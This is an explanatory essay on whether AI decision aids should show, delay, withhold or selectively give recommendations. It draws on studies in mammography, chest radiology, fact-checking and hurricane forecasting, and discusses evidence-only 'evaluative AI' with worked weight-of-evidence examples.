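# Showing or Withholding AI Recommendations: Effects on Independent Human Judgment

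## What it means to show or withhold an AI recommendation

AI decision support is the use of an AI system to help a person who makes the final decision, such as a doctor making a diagnosis or a judge deciding on bail. A recommendation is the answer or course of action that the AI proposes. Designers can show it immediately, leave it out, withhold it until the person has answered, or show it only in some cases. The usual reason for leaving a person in charge is that they should be able to complement the AI by overriding its wrong recommendations, as Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) write in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*. In practice, people often accept wrong recommendations and reject right ones, and how often they do each may depend on what the AI shows them.

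A radiologist reading a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, must decide whether to recall the woman for more tests. An AI has analysed the same image and recommends recall. The simplest design shows this recommendation as soon as the image opens. Another adds an explanation of the recommendation, such as a circle around one region and a note about its irregular edge. An evidence-only aid would instead list the evidence for and against cancer without recommending a decision. The screen could also show nothing from the AI until the radiologist has entered a reading, then show the recommendation and allow a revision. Or the AI could give recommendations on only some scans.

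Working systems mix these versions. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, followed 461,818 women through Germany's screening programme, in which two radiologists read every examination. For each examination, the radiologists could choose to use a viewer with AI support. The viewer tagged the scans the AI found least suspicious, more than half of the total, as "normal" from the start. For the scans the AI found most suspicious, the viewer showed nothing at first. If the radiologist read one of these as unsuspicious, an alert appeared with the suspect region marked, and the radiologist could accept or reject the alert. Among the 260,739 women in the AI group, the alert appeared 2,233 times. Radiologists accepted it 1,077 times, and 204 of those women had breast cancer.

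With the AI, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, and called back about the same share of women. The radiologists chose when to use the AI, and some of the researchers work for the company that makes it, so this is weaker evidence than a randomised trial would give. It is also unclear which feature helped, because everyone who used the viewer got both the early tags and the late alerts.

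### Content, timing and selection

These versions reflect three separate choices: what the person sees (content), whether they see it before or after forming a view (timing), and which cases get a recommendation (selection). A designer can combine these choices freely. The German alert, for example, is a recommendation with a location, shown late and on a small share of scans.

Separating the question of when to show a recommendation from whether to give one at all makes the arguments easier to follow, because people often object to recommendations for different reasons. Someone who worries that an early answer will influence the doctor's reading may accept a delay, but a delay won't satisfy someone who thinks an adviser shouldn't favor any option.

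An AI recommendation can be shown with supporting material, which people may use instead of the recommendation. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave 208 people an AI's prediction of whether a claim was true or false, its degree of certainty, and two source documents they could click to open. Some participants also got a written explanation. In earlier trial sessions, people had often read the documents and ignored the prediction, because the documents alone could settle the question. The researchers therefore asked participants to decide whether they would use the AI's prediction or do more research, instead of judging the claim true or false. The decision people are asked to make can thus affect whether they use the same display as a recommendation or only as a source of documents.

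*The Future of Breast Cancer Diagnosis in Japan with AI and Ultrasonography* sets out radiology's terms for when a doctor sees the AI's results. When the AI is the second reader, the doctor reads the images alone and then reviews them with the AI's results. When it is a concurrent reader, the doctor sees its results while reading the images. When it is the first reader, it picks out candidate regions and the doctor makes a diagnosis from those. Only the second-reader order is an answer-first design, in which a person records an answer, then sees the AI's recommendation and may revise. It is also the only one of the three that secures an independent judgment, meaning the answer a person reaches before, or without, learning the AI's. Researchers class answering first as a kind of cognitive forcing, which is any step that makes people think before they can accept advice.

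*The Value of AI Advice* (2024) gives the most formal treatment of selective advice, in which an AI adviser shows its recommendation only where it should help. In each case, the adviser either makes a recommendation or withholds it, leaving the person's own answer as the final decision. The adviser takes into account how likely this particular person is to accept the advice and what the resulting decision would gain or lose. The absence of a recommendation also gives the person information. For example, a German radiologist who calls a scan clear and sees no alert can infer that the AI did not rank the scan among the most suspicious.

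### The judge-advisor experiment

Much of the research on how people take advice uses the judge-advisor experiment, which Janet Sniezek and Timothy Buckley described in a 1995 paper. A person makes a judgment, receives advice and judges again. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, ran a version with AI advisers and 348 participants. In one task, participants read a short profile of a person, with details such as age, education, occupation and weekly hours. They predicted whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year and rated their confidence. They then saw the AI's prediction with a plain-language explanation, and had to pick out the features the AI had stressed to show that they had read it. Finally, they made a second prediction and rated their confidence again. The AI was right 70% of the time, and people working alone get 60 to 70% on such tasks, so the advice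 could help participants, but copying it was risky.

When the judgment is a number, researchers usually summarise the result as the weight of advice, the share of the distance towards the advice that the person travels:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a radiologist first puts the chance of cancer at 20%, the AI says 60%, and the radiologist settles on 30%. The weight of advice is (30 − 20) / (60 − 20), or 0.25. The weight is 0 if the radiologist ignores the AI's estimate and 1 if the radiologist adopts it. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), forecasters gave an average weight of 0.41 to a personal AI and 0.44 to a human expert.

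The formula is undefined when the advice equals the first estimate and unstable when the two are close, so the forecasting researchers dropped every case where they differed by less than five units. They also cut the ratios off at 0 and 1, so a person who moved away from the advice counts as having ignored it. An average of 0.4 can mean that everyone moved two-fifths of the way to the advice, or that two in five people copied it and the rest kept their first estimates.

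Giving advice a high weight can be justified. If the person and the AI are equally accurate and their errors are unrelated, the best policy is to average their estimates, which gives the advice a weight of 0.5. A more accurate adviser deserves a higher weight. The weight of advice alone therefore cannot reveal anchoring, in which a number or answer seen early pulls a later judgment further than its information value warrants.

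In the standard experiment, participants give their own answer before they see the AI's recommendation, so the results apply best to recommendations that arrive late. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on whether people rely on AI when they should, and 20 of them used this order. Schoeffer and colleagues point out that many decisions outside the laboratory don't include the step of answering first. A person who has already committed to an answer may also anchor on it instead of on the recommendation. To learn what an immediate recommendation does, researchers have to compare the final accuracy of a group that sees it at once with that of a group that answers first. Participants were also novices in 20 of the 22 experiments, and experts such as radiologists may well behave differently.

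### Why less overreliance can mean worse decisions

Overreliance is accepting a wrong AI recommendation, and underreliance is rejecting a correct one. A radiologist overrelies by sending a woman home because the AI missed her tumour, and underrelies by dismissing a correct alert.

Researchers count these errors in different ways. Suppose the radiologist's first reading is "clear", the AI's recommendation is also "clear", and both are wrong. Raees and Papangelis explain that one common scoring method counts this as overreliance, because the final answer matches a wrong recommendation, while another does not count it. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) takes the stricter position that researchers cannot infer reliance when the person and the AI agreed from the start. Overreliance rates from two studies may therefore measure different things.

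People who favor withholding recommendations largely want to reduce overreliance, but whatever makes people doubt wrong recommendations can also make them doubt right ones. *Beyond Recommender* (2024) compares an AI that recommends with one that only analyses the case and one that plays devil's advocate. People overrelied less but underrelied more with the devil's advocate than with the recommender, whether the AI performed well or badly. The analyser reduced both overreliance and underreliance where the AI performed poorly.

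Whether such a trade is worth making depends on how often the AI is right. Call that share *a*. Then:

final accuracy = *a* × P(right when the AI is right) + (1 − *a*) × P(right when the AI is wrong)

Suppose radiologists use the same AI under two designs, with invented figures. Design A shows the recommendation at once, and the radiologists decide correctly on 95% of the scans that the AI gets right and 20% of those it gets wrong. Design B makes them answer before they see the recommendation, and the figures are 88% and 50%. Because the only choices are recall and no recall, radiologists who decide incorrectly when the AI is wrong have accepted its recommendation. They therefore accept 80% of the AI's wrong recommendations under design A and 50% under design B, so design B produces much less overreliance.

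With an AI that is 90% accurate, though, design A gives 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 20% = 87.5%, and design B gives 0.9 × 88% + 0.1 × 50% = 84.2%. Design B's radiologists catch more of the AI's mistakes, but the AI makes too few for this to make up for the correct recommendations they reject. With an AI that is 60% accurate, design B does better, with 72.8% against 65% for design A.

| AI's accuracy | Final accuracy, design A | Final accuracy, design B |
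|---|---|---|
| 60% | 65.0% | 72.8% |
| 70% | 72.5% | 76.6% |
| 80% | 80.0% | 80.4% |
| 90% | 87.5% | 84.2% |

Design A is 7 points better when the AI is right and 30 points worse when it is wrong, so the two designs tie when the AI's accuracy, *a*, satisfies 7*a* = 30(1 − *a*), which is about 81%. At 90% accuracy, the AI alone would do better than either design. Schoeffer and colleagues use "complementarity" only for cases in which a person's involvement makes the decisions better than the AI's alone. In this example, neither design achieves that once the AI is more than about 81% accurate.

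The calculation holds the four percentages fixed as the AI improves, but people tend to rely more on a system that performs well. It also counts all errors equally, although a missed cancer is worse than an unnecessary second appointment. A hospital might reasonably prefer the less accurate design if its errors did less harm.

How often people follow the AI does not determine how accurate their decisions are. Schoeffer and colleagues take ten yes-or-no decisions in which the AI is right seven times and the person follows it seven times. If the person follows the seven correct recommendations, every decision is right. If the person follows all three wrong ones and four of the right ones, accuracy is 40%. Someone who follows seven but cannot tell good recommendations from bad would average 58%, below the AI's own 70%. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) builds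 on this distinction between how often people follow the AI and which recommendations they follow. It separates two losses, one from following the AI too much or too little and the other from failing to distinguish when to follow it.

In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, four radiologists gave a second opinion on real scans that either an AI or another radiologist had read first. Their odds of overturning a wrong first opinion were about twice as high when it came from the AI. Final accuracy was still lower when the AI read first, but the AI's first opinions were also less accurate, at 80.8% against 85.0% for the human readers.

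### Four views and what divides them

People who favour showing the recommendation think it is often the most useful thing the AI has to offer, and that hiding it makes decisions less accurate. Advocates of evidence-only aids want the person to weigh the reasons for and against each option, so that the decision is their own. Others would delay the recommendation so that the person thinks first but still gets the AI's answer in time to use it. Supporters of selective advice want the AI to give a recommendation only in cases where it is likely to improve the result.

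Part of the disagreement is factual, and experiments can test whether an early recommendation sways people more than it should, whether people do as well with evidence as with an answer, and whether giving their own answer first makes them more careful or only more stubborn. A doctor who has relied on the AI for years may also lose the ability to do the task unaided, which is called deskilling, and then be unable to catch the AI's errors. A harder question concerns the adviser's influence over its principal, the person it serves, who makes the decision. An adviser that names no preferred option still chooses which facts to present, and it may be able to steer the principal just as well that way.

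## The case for showing the recommendation

If an AI is more accurate than the person it advises, hiding its answer leads to more wrong decisions. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) describes an experiment in which people judged whether hotel reviews were fake. People working alone were right 55% of the time, the AI was right 73% of the time, and people who saw the AI's answer were right 69% of the time. Hiding the answer would have meant 14 more wrong decisions in every 100. In a hospital, a court or a ministry, such errors affect patients, defendants or citizens, who have no say in what the doctor, judge or official sees. On this view, withholding the AI's answer to protect the decision-maker's independence exposes other people to more errors.

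The argument for showing the recommendation holds only if the AI is better at the task than the people it advises. Its answer must also give them information they could not get from the evidence alone, or an aid that shows only the evidence would work just as well. And people must use the answer well enough to make better judgments than they would without it.

### Is the AI better at the task?

Weather forecasters can check this easily because they can measure how far each forecast was from the storm's actual position. It is harder for courts, because a judge who keeps a defendant in jail never learns whether that person would have come back for trial. Court records therefore include outcomes only for the people whom judges released. Economists call this the selective labels problem. It also affects medicine, because doctors order follow-up tests mainly for patients who already look ill.

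Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, got around the problem by asking five experienced chest radiologists to assess 324 patients and using the panel's average opinion as the standard. By that standard, an AI trained on about 250,000 chest X-rays was more accurate than 78% of the 227 professional radiologists in the experiment. Because the standard is expert agreement rather than proof of disease, an AI that spotted something the whole panel had missed would score lower for it.

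The answer can also differ between tasks in the same field. epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026) summarises a JAMA article by Emanuel and colleagues, who expect AI working alone to overtake doctors at tasks such as diagnosis and prescribing. In one study they cite, OpenAI's o3 model ranked the right diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases. Internal medicine physicians, who worked on only some of those cases, did so 15.9% of the time. Emanuel and colleagues make an exception for radiology, where they think AI alone has not reliably beaten doctors. Nearly all their data come from written or simulated cases, and two of the four authors have a commercial stake in autonomous care.

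### What the answer adds to the evidence

X-rays are a good test of whether an AI's recommendation adds information, because the radiologist and the AI look at the same image. Agarwal and colleagues scored each by how well they ranked patients with a condition above patients without it, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The AI scored 0.85. Combining its predictions with the radiologists' own in the best possible way would score 0.88, better than 86% of the radiologists. The AI's predictions therefore contained information from the image that most radiologists had missed.

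An evidence-only aid could convey some of this by pointing to a faint shadow. But it could not easily show how much weight to give the shadow, which the AI learned from a quarter of a million earlier images. The AI's probability reflects that weighting in a single number.

An AI recommendation adds less when people can check the evidence themselves, as Warren and colleagues saw in their early fact-checking sessions. It is likely to add most when people must weigh many small cues, and least when one document is enough to settle the question.

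### How well people use the answer

Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, an AI alone and the two together. The pooled differences below are in Hedges' *g*, which expresses a gap between two averages in standard deviations.

| People with AI, compared with | Which was better alone | Hedges' *g* |
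|---|---|---|
| People alone | All results | +0.64 |
| People alone | The AI | +0.74 |
| The better of the two alone | All results | −0.23 |
| The better of the two alone | The AI | −0.54 |
| The better of the two alone | People | +0.46 |

When a designer must leave the decision with a person, the relevant comparison is between people with the AI's help and people alone, and people did better with the help. The gain was larger where the AI alone was better than people alone. The paper is better known for finding that people and AI together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone.

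The direction of that second result depended on whether people or the AI did better alone. In the experiment with hotel reviews, people also classified photographs of birds, using the same interface and an AI with the same 73% accuracy. They were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesize that people who are good at a task also know when to trust themselves, which would explain the pattern.

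The results varied widely between experiments. The meta-analysis compares AI help with no AI help, so it can't show whether an immediate recommendation works better than a delayed one. As the break-even example showed, that can depend on how accurate the AI is.

Advocates of showing the recommendation have more trouble explaining the radiology experiment. Agarwal and colleagues gave radiologists an X-ray alone or with the AI's probabilities, the patient's clinical history, or both. The history included the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results, none of which the AI had used. Seeing the AI's probabilities moved the radiologists' estimates about 18% closer to the AI's, but on average their estimates came no closer to the panel's standard. Seeing the clinical history cut their average distance from the standard by 4%.

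The flat average hides gains and losses that cancel out. The predictions helped when the AI was confident that a condition was absent, and did harm when its probability was in the middle of the range. Someone who combined the two sources correctly would never do worse on average for having more information, so the radiologists must have been making some kind of mistake. Agarwal and colleagues describe it with a model of how a radiologist revises an estimate:

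log-odds after seeing the AI = *d* × own log-odds + *b* × evidence from the AI

The log-odds are the logarithm of the chance that the condition is present divided by the chance that it is absent. A perfect reasoner would set both weights at 1 and count as evidence only what the AI adds to the radiologist's own reading. In the best-fitting version of the model, *d* was 0.88 and *b* was 0.26, so the radiologists gave the AI far too little weight. But underweighting cannot explain the harm, because a person who only underweights the AI still moves in the right direction, though not far enough, and is better off for having seen it.

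The harm came instead from the radiologists treating the AI's prediction as if it were independent of their own reading, when both came largely from the same image. In an invented example, one patient in five has a condition. A radiologist sees a striking shadow and puts the chance at 70%, and the AI gives 40%. Because 40% is above the usual 20%, it looks like further evidence of disease, and the fitted weights would raise the radiologist's estimate to about 73%. But if the AI has analysed the same shadow and still gives only 40%, the radiologist should probably lower the estimate. In the 22.5% of assessments where treating the prediction as independent evidence would move the estimate in the wrong direction, the radiologists did worse with the AI than without it.

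These two errors call for different remedies. If people give good advice too little weight, hiding it makes the problem worse, and training people or stating the AI's record more clearly might help. Double counting is a reason to withhold some predictions, mainly the uncertain ones.

### What researchers have found since

Both results are somewhat dated, because the meta-analysis stops in mid-2023 and the radiology experiment, first reported that year, used an image classifier from 2019. But *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), an experiment on how people revise beliefs after an AI recommendation, also found underweighting. Participants gave too much weight to their own first assessments, even though the AI was often more accurate. They appeared to give the AI more weight when they believed it was more accurate, which suggests that showing its track record alongside the recommendation could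 help.

Radiologists may also respond differently to AI with practice. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) followed radiologists who used an AI in ordinary hospital work to look for pulmonary embolism, a blockage in a lung artery. Their disagreement with the AI fell sharply and then levelled off. They may have learned when the AI was right, or they may have stopped checking. The German mammography results are more encouraging, although they did not come from a randomised trial.

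*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5-mini, a small language model from 2025, on questions ranging from graduate-level science to spotting deception. On the questions where the model was least confident, people saw its two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. Their accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the model's own 37.7%. The gain was 17.4 percentage points where the model was right and 5.3 points where it was wrong, though the smaller gain could be due to chance.

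Xu and colleagues interpret that gap as overreliance. But accuracy did not measurably fall even where the model was wrong, which matters more for the narrower question of whether to show the answers at all. Showing two candidates may have limited the harm, since the second was sometimes correct. The participants were also members of the public recruited online, and experts might catch more of the model's mistakes.

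### Hurricane forecasting in 2026

Outside the laboratory, forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center consult many computer models before predicting a storm's track and strength. They make these predictions every six hours during a storm, for up to five days ahead. Since 2025, the models they consult have included Google DeepMind's AI model.

*Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) compares the center's official forecasts for 2025 with those of the models. DeepMind's track forecasts were slightly more accurate than the official ones from 12 to 72 hours ahead in the Atlantic, and more accurate from 48 to 120 hours ahead in the eastern Pacific. The official forecasts beat almost every other model. They set accuracy records in the eastern Pacific, although storms there were somewhat easier to predict than usual.

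The gap looked larger in 2026. In Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026), the hurricane specialist Michael Lowry compares forecasts for the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific up to 6 September. DeepMind's track forecasts outperformed the official ones by as much as 30% at five days, while the two were about level on storm strength. These figures are interim, and a full check of the season is probably months away, since the center published its report on 2025 in March 2026. The Atlantic sample will also be small, as Commander (2026), in *NOAA Appears to Signal Hurricane Season Is Over*, counts only ten named storms there, compared with 20 in the eastern Pacific.

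Meszaros (2026), in *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*, reports that conventional models first predicted that Hurricane Isaias would head towards southeastern Louisiana in October. DeepMind's model predicted from the start that it would hit the western Florida Panhandle, where it came ashore. Forecasters without access to that forecast might well have warned the wrong part of the coast first.

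Forecasters could see DeepMind's tracks all season and still issued less accurate ones on average. Some of the gap may come from underweighting the AI, as radiologists did, but some is deliberate. A model's forecast can swing from one run to the next, and officials planning an evacuation need a steady one. Local 10 explains that the center knowingly gives up some accuracy for consistency. When Hurricane Lowell approached Hawaii in September, DeepMind had the lowest average track error, but its forecasts shifted around at first while the official forecast moved steadily east. James Franklin, a former branch chief at the center, thought the official forecast had settled on the right track sooner.

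The forecasters also have to decide which models to trust. Lowry says the European Centre's AI model was promising in 2025 at predicting a storm's track, but worse at predicting its strength than a simple forecast from past averages. In eNCA's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026), the hurricane center's operations chief, Dan Brown, says an algorithm doesn't look at live aircraft and satellite data to work out a storm's current structure. The average errors can't show whether forecasters departed from DeepMind's track for good reasons like these or because they were reluctant to follow it.

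### Why not let the AI decide?

Critics can argue that if people with an AI are less accurate than the AI alone, this evidence seems to favour automation over advice. epocrates cites a study in which GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 76% for doctors using it. Agarwal and colleagues calculated that the best way to divide up their X-rays was to give most cases either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who had not seen its prediction. Even when they assumed that a missed diagnosis was extremely harmful, radiologists took part in only 51% of cases, mostly without seeing the AI's prediction.

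Sorting cases this way also has limits. Xu and colleagues tried to send each question to whichever was more likely to be right, people or the AI. The majority answer among people scored 49.9%, and the AI scored 68.9%. The best mixture scored 69.3%, a gain over the AI alone that was too small for the study to detect reliably. People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of the questions, and the AI's stated confidence was little help in identifying them.

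Where law or ethics requires a person to decide, the choice is again between showing the AI's answer and hiding it. If automation is allowed, defenders of showing the answer reply that people know things the AI doesn't. The value of clinical history in the radiology experiment supports them, as do the hurricane center's aircraft data. But this advantage may not last. The 2019 classifier could process only images, and if a hospital can also give its AI the patient's notes, the radiologist will have less information that the AI lacks.

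The reply from values is more durable, because better data do not determine how bad each kind of error is. In the radiology experiment, the typical radiologist treated a false alarm as half as bad as a missed condition. Someone with those priorities should order treatment or follow-up whenever the chance of disease exceeds one in three, and someone who minds false alarms more should require a higher probability. An AI that gives a probability leaves this choice to the person it advises, whereas a recommended action already has a threshold built in. The accuracy argument is therefore strongest for predictions. A mayor can fully accept DeepMind's predicted storm track and still have to decide how many needless evacuations are worth one life saved.

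## The case for giving evidence and no recommendation

The radiologists who double-counted the AI's predictions saw a number on the screen and had to decide how to use it. Some researchers think decision-makers shouldn't be given this task. In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, the computer scientist Tim Miller (2023) instead proposes "evaluative AI", a tool that gives evidence for and against whichever answers the person is considering and normally recommends none of them.

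Miller introduces the idea by describing two friends with excellent judgement. Bluster always tells you what to do, even when unsure, and then gives reasons. Prudence asks what you are thinking of doing, gives you the evidence for and against it, and does the same for any alternative you raise, but never gives an answer. When Miller put the choice to an audience of more than 100 people, only three preferred Bluster. The poll didn't test how well people decide with either kind of help. Miller expects people in experiments to choose whichever aid means less work.

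### Miller's argument

Miller attributes much overreliance and underreliance on AI to fixation, in which a person looks for support for one hypothesis and neglects the rest. A recommendation gives people something to fixate on before they have thought of alternatives.

Explaining the recommendation doesn't solve this, because the explanation covers only the evidence for the recommended answer and against the others. A doctor who suspects a different disease learns nothing about the evidence for it. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) distinguishes judging the case ("Is this a match?") from judging the AI's advice ("Should I trust this output?"). A person who sees a recommendation ends up judging the advice, whereas Miller wants AI to help people check their own decisions.

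Miller also draws on the philosopher Charles Peirce's account of abductive reasoning to argue that skilled people don't work by accepting or rejecting proposals. In Peirce's account, someone notices a puzzling fact, thinks of possible explanations and looks for evidence for and against each. The psychologist Gary Klein found that experts use intuition to reach a short list and then test the options one at a time. In a 2003 study of trainee anaesthetists, those who fixated on their first idea did poorly, and those who kept an open mind did little better. The best trainees jumped to a conclusion and then looked for evidence against it. An aid that fits this pattern would let people form their own hunches and help to test them.

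Miller's last premise is that the decision-maker should control which options to examine, and when. Delaying the recommendation doesn't give them this control, because Bluster still gives an opinion afterwards.

The point about explanations is hard to dispute, but an AI could recommend one option and still give balanced evidence on all of them. The case for withholding the recommendation therefore depends on whether people fixate on the AI's answer once they have seen it, and whether balanced evidence would undo that. Miller admits that much of the research on people disengaging from explanations used members of the public with little at stake, and that experts may behave differently.

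Miller sketches such a tool for diagnosing skin lesions. The tool highlights three of seven possible diagnoses as likely. The doctor picks a diagnosis, say basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer. The tool lists the lesion's colour, location on the back, scarring and occasional bleeding as evidence for that diagnosis, and its asymmetry, itchiness and recent change of colour as evidence against it. The doctor can then open another diagnosis and compare.

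### How to weigh evidence

Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, built a working version with a statistical method called weight of evidence. For each feature of a case, the method asks how much more often the feature occurs when a hypothesis is true than when it is false. This is the likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = P(feature if the hypothesis is true) / P(feature if it is false)

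The weight of evidence is the logarithm of this ratio. A positive weight supports the hypothesis, a negative weight counts against it, and zero means that the feature is uninformative. Alvarez-Melis, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability*, show how the weights fit into Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence:

log posterior odds = log prior odds + sum of the log likelihood ratios

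The prior odds are how likely the hypothesis was before anyone looked at these features, and the posterior odds are how likely it is afterwards.

In an invented example, one in five of the suspicious moles a clinic sees is melanoma, so the prior odds are 1 to 4. One of these moles has an irregular border, which is six times as common in melanomas as in other moles, and an even colour, which is half as common in melanomas.

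| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Weight (natural log) | Odds of melanoma | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before looking | – | – | 1 to 4 | 20% |
| Irregular border | 6 | +1.79 | 3 to 2 | 60% |
| Even colour | 1/2 | −0.69 | 3 to 4 | 43% |

Multiplying the odds gives 1/4 × 6 × 1/2 = 3/4, and odds of 3 to 4 are a probability of 3/7, or about 43%. Adding the logarithms gives the same result and lets the screen show each feature as a bar pointing for or against melanoma.

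Adding the weights works only if the features are independent once the diagnosis is fixed. Suppose the mole is also asymmetric, and that asymmetry by itself has a ratio of 4. Multiplying by 4 would raise the odds to 3 to 1, or 75%. But moles with irregular borders tend to be asymmetric anyway. If, among moles that share the first two features, asymmetry is only 1.5 times as common in melanomas as in benign moles, the correct odds are 9 to 8, or about 53%. An aid that ignores this overlap double-counts evidence, as the radiologists did. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues therefore calculate each weight given the features already counted. Le and colleagues used a simpler model that assumes independence, though their method also works with other models.

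Most cases have more features than a user wants to read, so the aid also needs a rule for choosing which to show. *A Hypothesis-Driven Approach to Explainable Goal Recognition* (Alshehri, Alotaibi and colleagues, 2025) illustrates one such rule with a car that might be heading for a park, a petrol station or a supermarket. The aid keeps a running weight for each destination as the car moves. The weight for the petrol station rises to 0.26 after a right turn, then falls to −0.11 once the car has passed the turn-off. For each destination, the aid shows the moment when the weight was highest as evidence for it and a moment when the weight dropped sharply as evidence against it. This keeps the display short, but a user who added the petrol station's two figures would get a positive total, even though the running weight is already negative.

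### When evidence amounts to a recommendation

Readers can calculate the "43%" from the melanoma table by simple multiplication. Le and colleagues point out that if all the hypotheses start out equally likely, the one with the largest total weight is the AI's own prediction. Their aid hid the prediction but showed the weights for every option. In one test question, the weights favoured a wrong option and participants chose it, which raises doubt about how much hiding the prediction achieved.

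One answer is that a probability doesn't determine what to do. If the probability of melanoma is 43%, a dermatologist with the typical radiologist's threshold of one in three should take a biopsy, but one who thinks a needless biopsy is as bad as a missed melanoma should not. The weights imply that melanoma is somewhat less likely than not, and the doctor decides whether to take a biopsy. Miller acknowledges that the weights don't help with the values behind that choice, but thinks the same is true of every rival design.

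The doctor may also start from different odds, because a likelihood ratio does not account for how common a disease is. A specialist whose patients are at high risk might begin at even odds, and the same two features then give odds of 3 to 1, or a probability of 75%. Le and colleagues also add an importance factor that multiplies each weight. If thick hair on the skin happens to carry a large weight, a clinician who knows that hair is irrelevant can set its factor to zero.

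A display can reasonably be counted as evidence rather than a recommendation if the person must still add something to reach an answer, such as a starting probability, a judgement of relevance or a view of which error is worse. If the screen shows the prior odds, all the weights and their total, and the question is purely factual, the AI has effectively recommended an answer. The melanoma display gives evidence when the question is whether to operate, but it is much closer to a recommendation when the question is what the mole is.

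Highlighting a shortlist of three diagnoses out of seven is milder than naming one, but a tool that narrowed the list to a single diagnosis would be making a recommendation. Miller suggests that the tool might withhold probabilities, because people may fixate on the most likely option as they would on a recommendation.

Holmberg, Riveiro and Ziemke, in *How do Levels of Automation in AI-Assisted Decision-Making Influence Cognitive Engagement?*, place evaluative AI midway between unaided judgement and automation, because the machine still does the analysis and the person typically has no part in producing the evidence. They contrast it with a "reflection machine", which asks questions about the person's reasoning and offers no analysis. By that standard, Prudence is more intrusive than Miller suggests, because she has already decided what counts as evidence.

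### Resting evaluative AI on formal argument

Weight of evidence links each feature directly to a hypothesis, but real disputes involve longer chains of reasoning. A doctor may doubt a test result because of how the laboratory handled the sample, and a diagnosis is both a conclusion from the symptoms and a reason for a treatment. *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI* (Yin, Miller and colleagues, 2026) proposes representing these links with computational argumentation, a branch of AI that models a debate as a network of claims that support or attack one another.

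Each claim in the network gets an initial weight between 0 and 1 for its plausibility or importance, and each link gets a weight for its influence. An algorithm then calculates each claim's final strength from its initial weight and the strengths of the claims that support or attack it. In a medical example, symptoms such as fever and cough feed into diagnoses such as viral pneumonia and asthma, which support or attack three treatments. If every claim starts at 0.5 and every link has a weight of 1, antiviral drugs and antibiotics both end at 0.40, and a bronchodilator, which opens the airways, ends at 0.31.

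The main attraction is that users can challenge the result at any point. A doctor who doubts that the cough is a reliable symptom can lower its weight, or add a missing argument, and see the ranking change. The system can also calculate how much a weight would have to change for a treatment to reach a given strength. Yin and colleagues list rules that a sensible ranking should obey. For example, new evidence in favour of a hypothesis should never lower its rank, and two hypotheses with identical evidence should tie. Several existing algorithms obey these rules, but it is unclear whether any also obeys the rule that small changes in the evidence shouldn't drastically change the ranking.

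The proposal is a position paper, so there is no working system to judge yet. It also assumes a correctly built network, and Yin and colleagues call building one a core bottleneck. If users can add arguments, some may add misleading ones, so Yin and colleagues suggest restricting who can contribute or giving less weight to untrusted sources.

The ranking is harder to reconcile with evaluative AI. In 2023 Miller counted ranked lists of options as a form of recommendation. Placing one treatment at the top marks it as the preferred option, even if the user can see and edit the reasoning behind it. Yin and colleagues say the ranking reflects the system's "preferences" and is not a final decision, but an ordinary recommendation isn't final either, since the person can reject it. The network of arguments could still serve as an evidence-only aid if the designer left out the final ranking.

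### Objections and replies

The most obvious objection is that reading evidence takes time and effort. Miller concedes that evaluative AI is unlikely to reduce mental effort and that people may dislike it. Benk and Miller report that, in one of the tests, people given only evidence took 48.5 seconds per decision, against 28.9 for those given only a recommendation. One reply is that a good aid still saves work compared with no aid, because it shortens the list of options and puts the most important evidence first. Miller's main reply is to limit the proposal to important, infrequent decisions for which a person is accountable and has time to think. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) suggests medicine, law and critical infrastructure. But medicine includes both difficult diagnoses and mammography programmes with hundreds of thousands of scans, and Miller accepts that recommendations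 may be better for decisions made in large numbers.

People may also use the aid to confirm their first hunch. *What's the Difference?* (2026) cites the psychologist Raymond Nickerson's account of confirmation bias, which affects what people search for, how they read ambiguous evidence and what they remember, mostly unintentionally. Letting users choose which hypotheses to examine seems to encourage biased searching, since someone who doesn't think of melanoma won't ask about it.

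Advocates reply that the tool shows the evidence against a hunch as soon as the user asks about it. That would be an improvement on the tools described in MITRE's *Intelligence After Next*, which help intelligence analysts find supporting evidence but do little to help them find contradictory evidence. The shortlist can also include options the user has missed. Miller also suggests that the tool could intervene when the user's choice conflicts strongly with its assessment, and show the answers it rates most likely. That would probably catch some bad hunches, but only by bringing back something close to a recommendation in the cases where it matters most.

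Biased reading is harder to prevent. Because the weights don't determine the answer, people can explain away evidence they dislike. A doctor who can dismiss hair as irrelevant can also dismiss an irregular border, and doing so lowers the estimated probability of melanoma from 43% to 11%.

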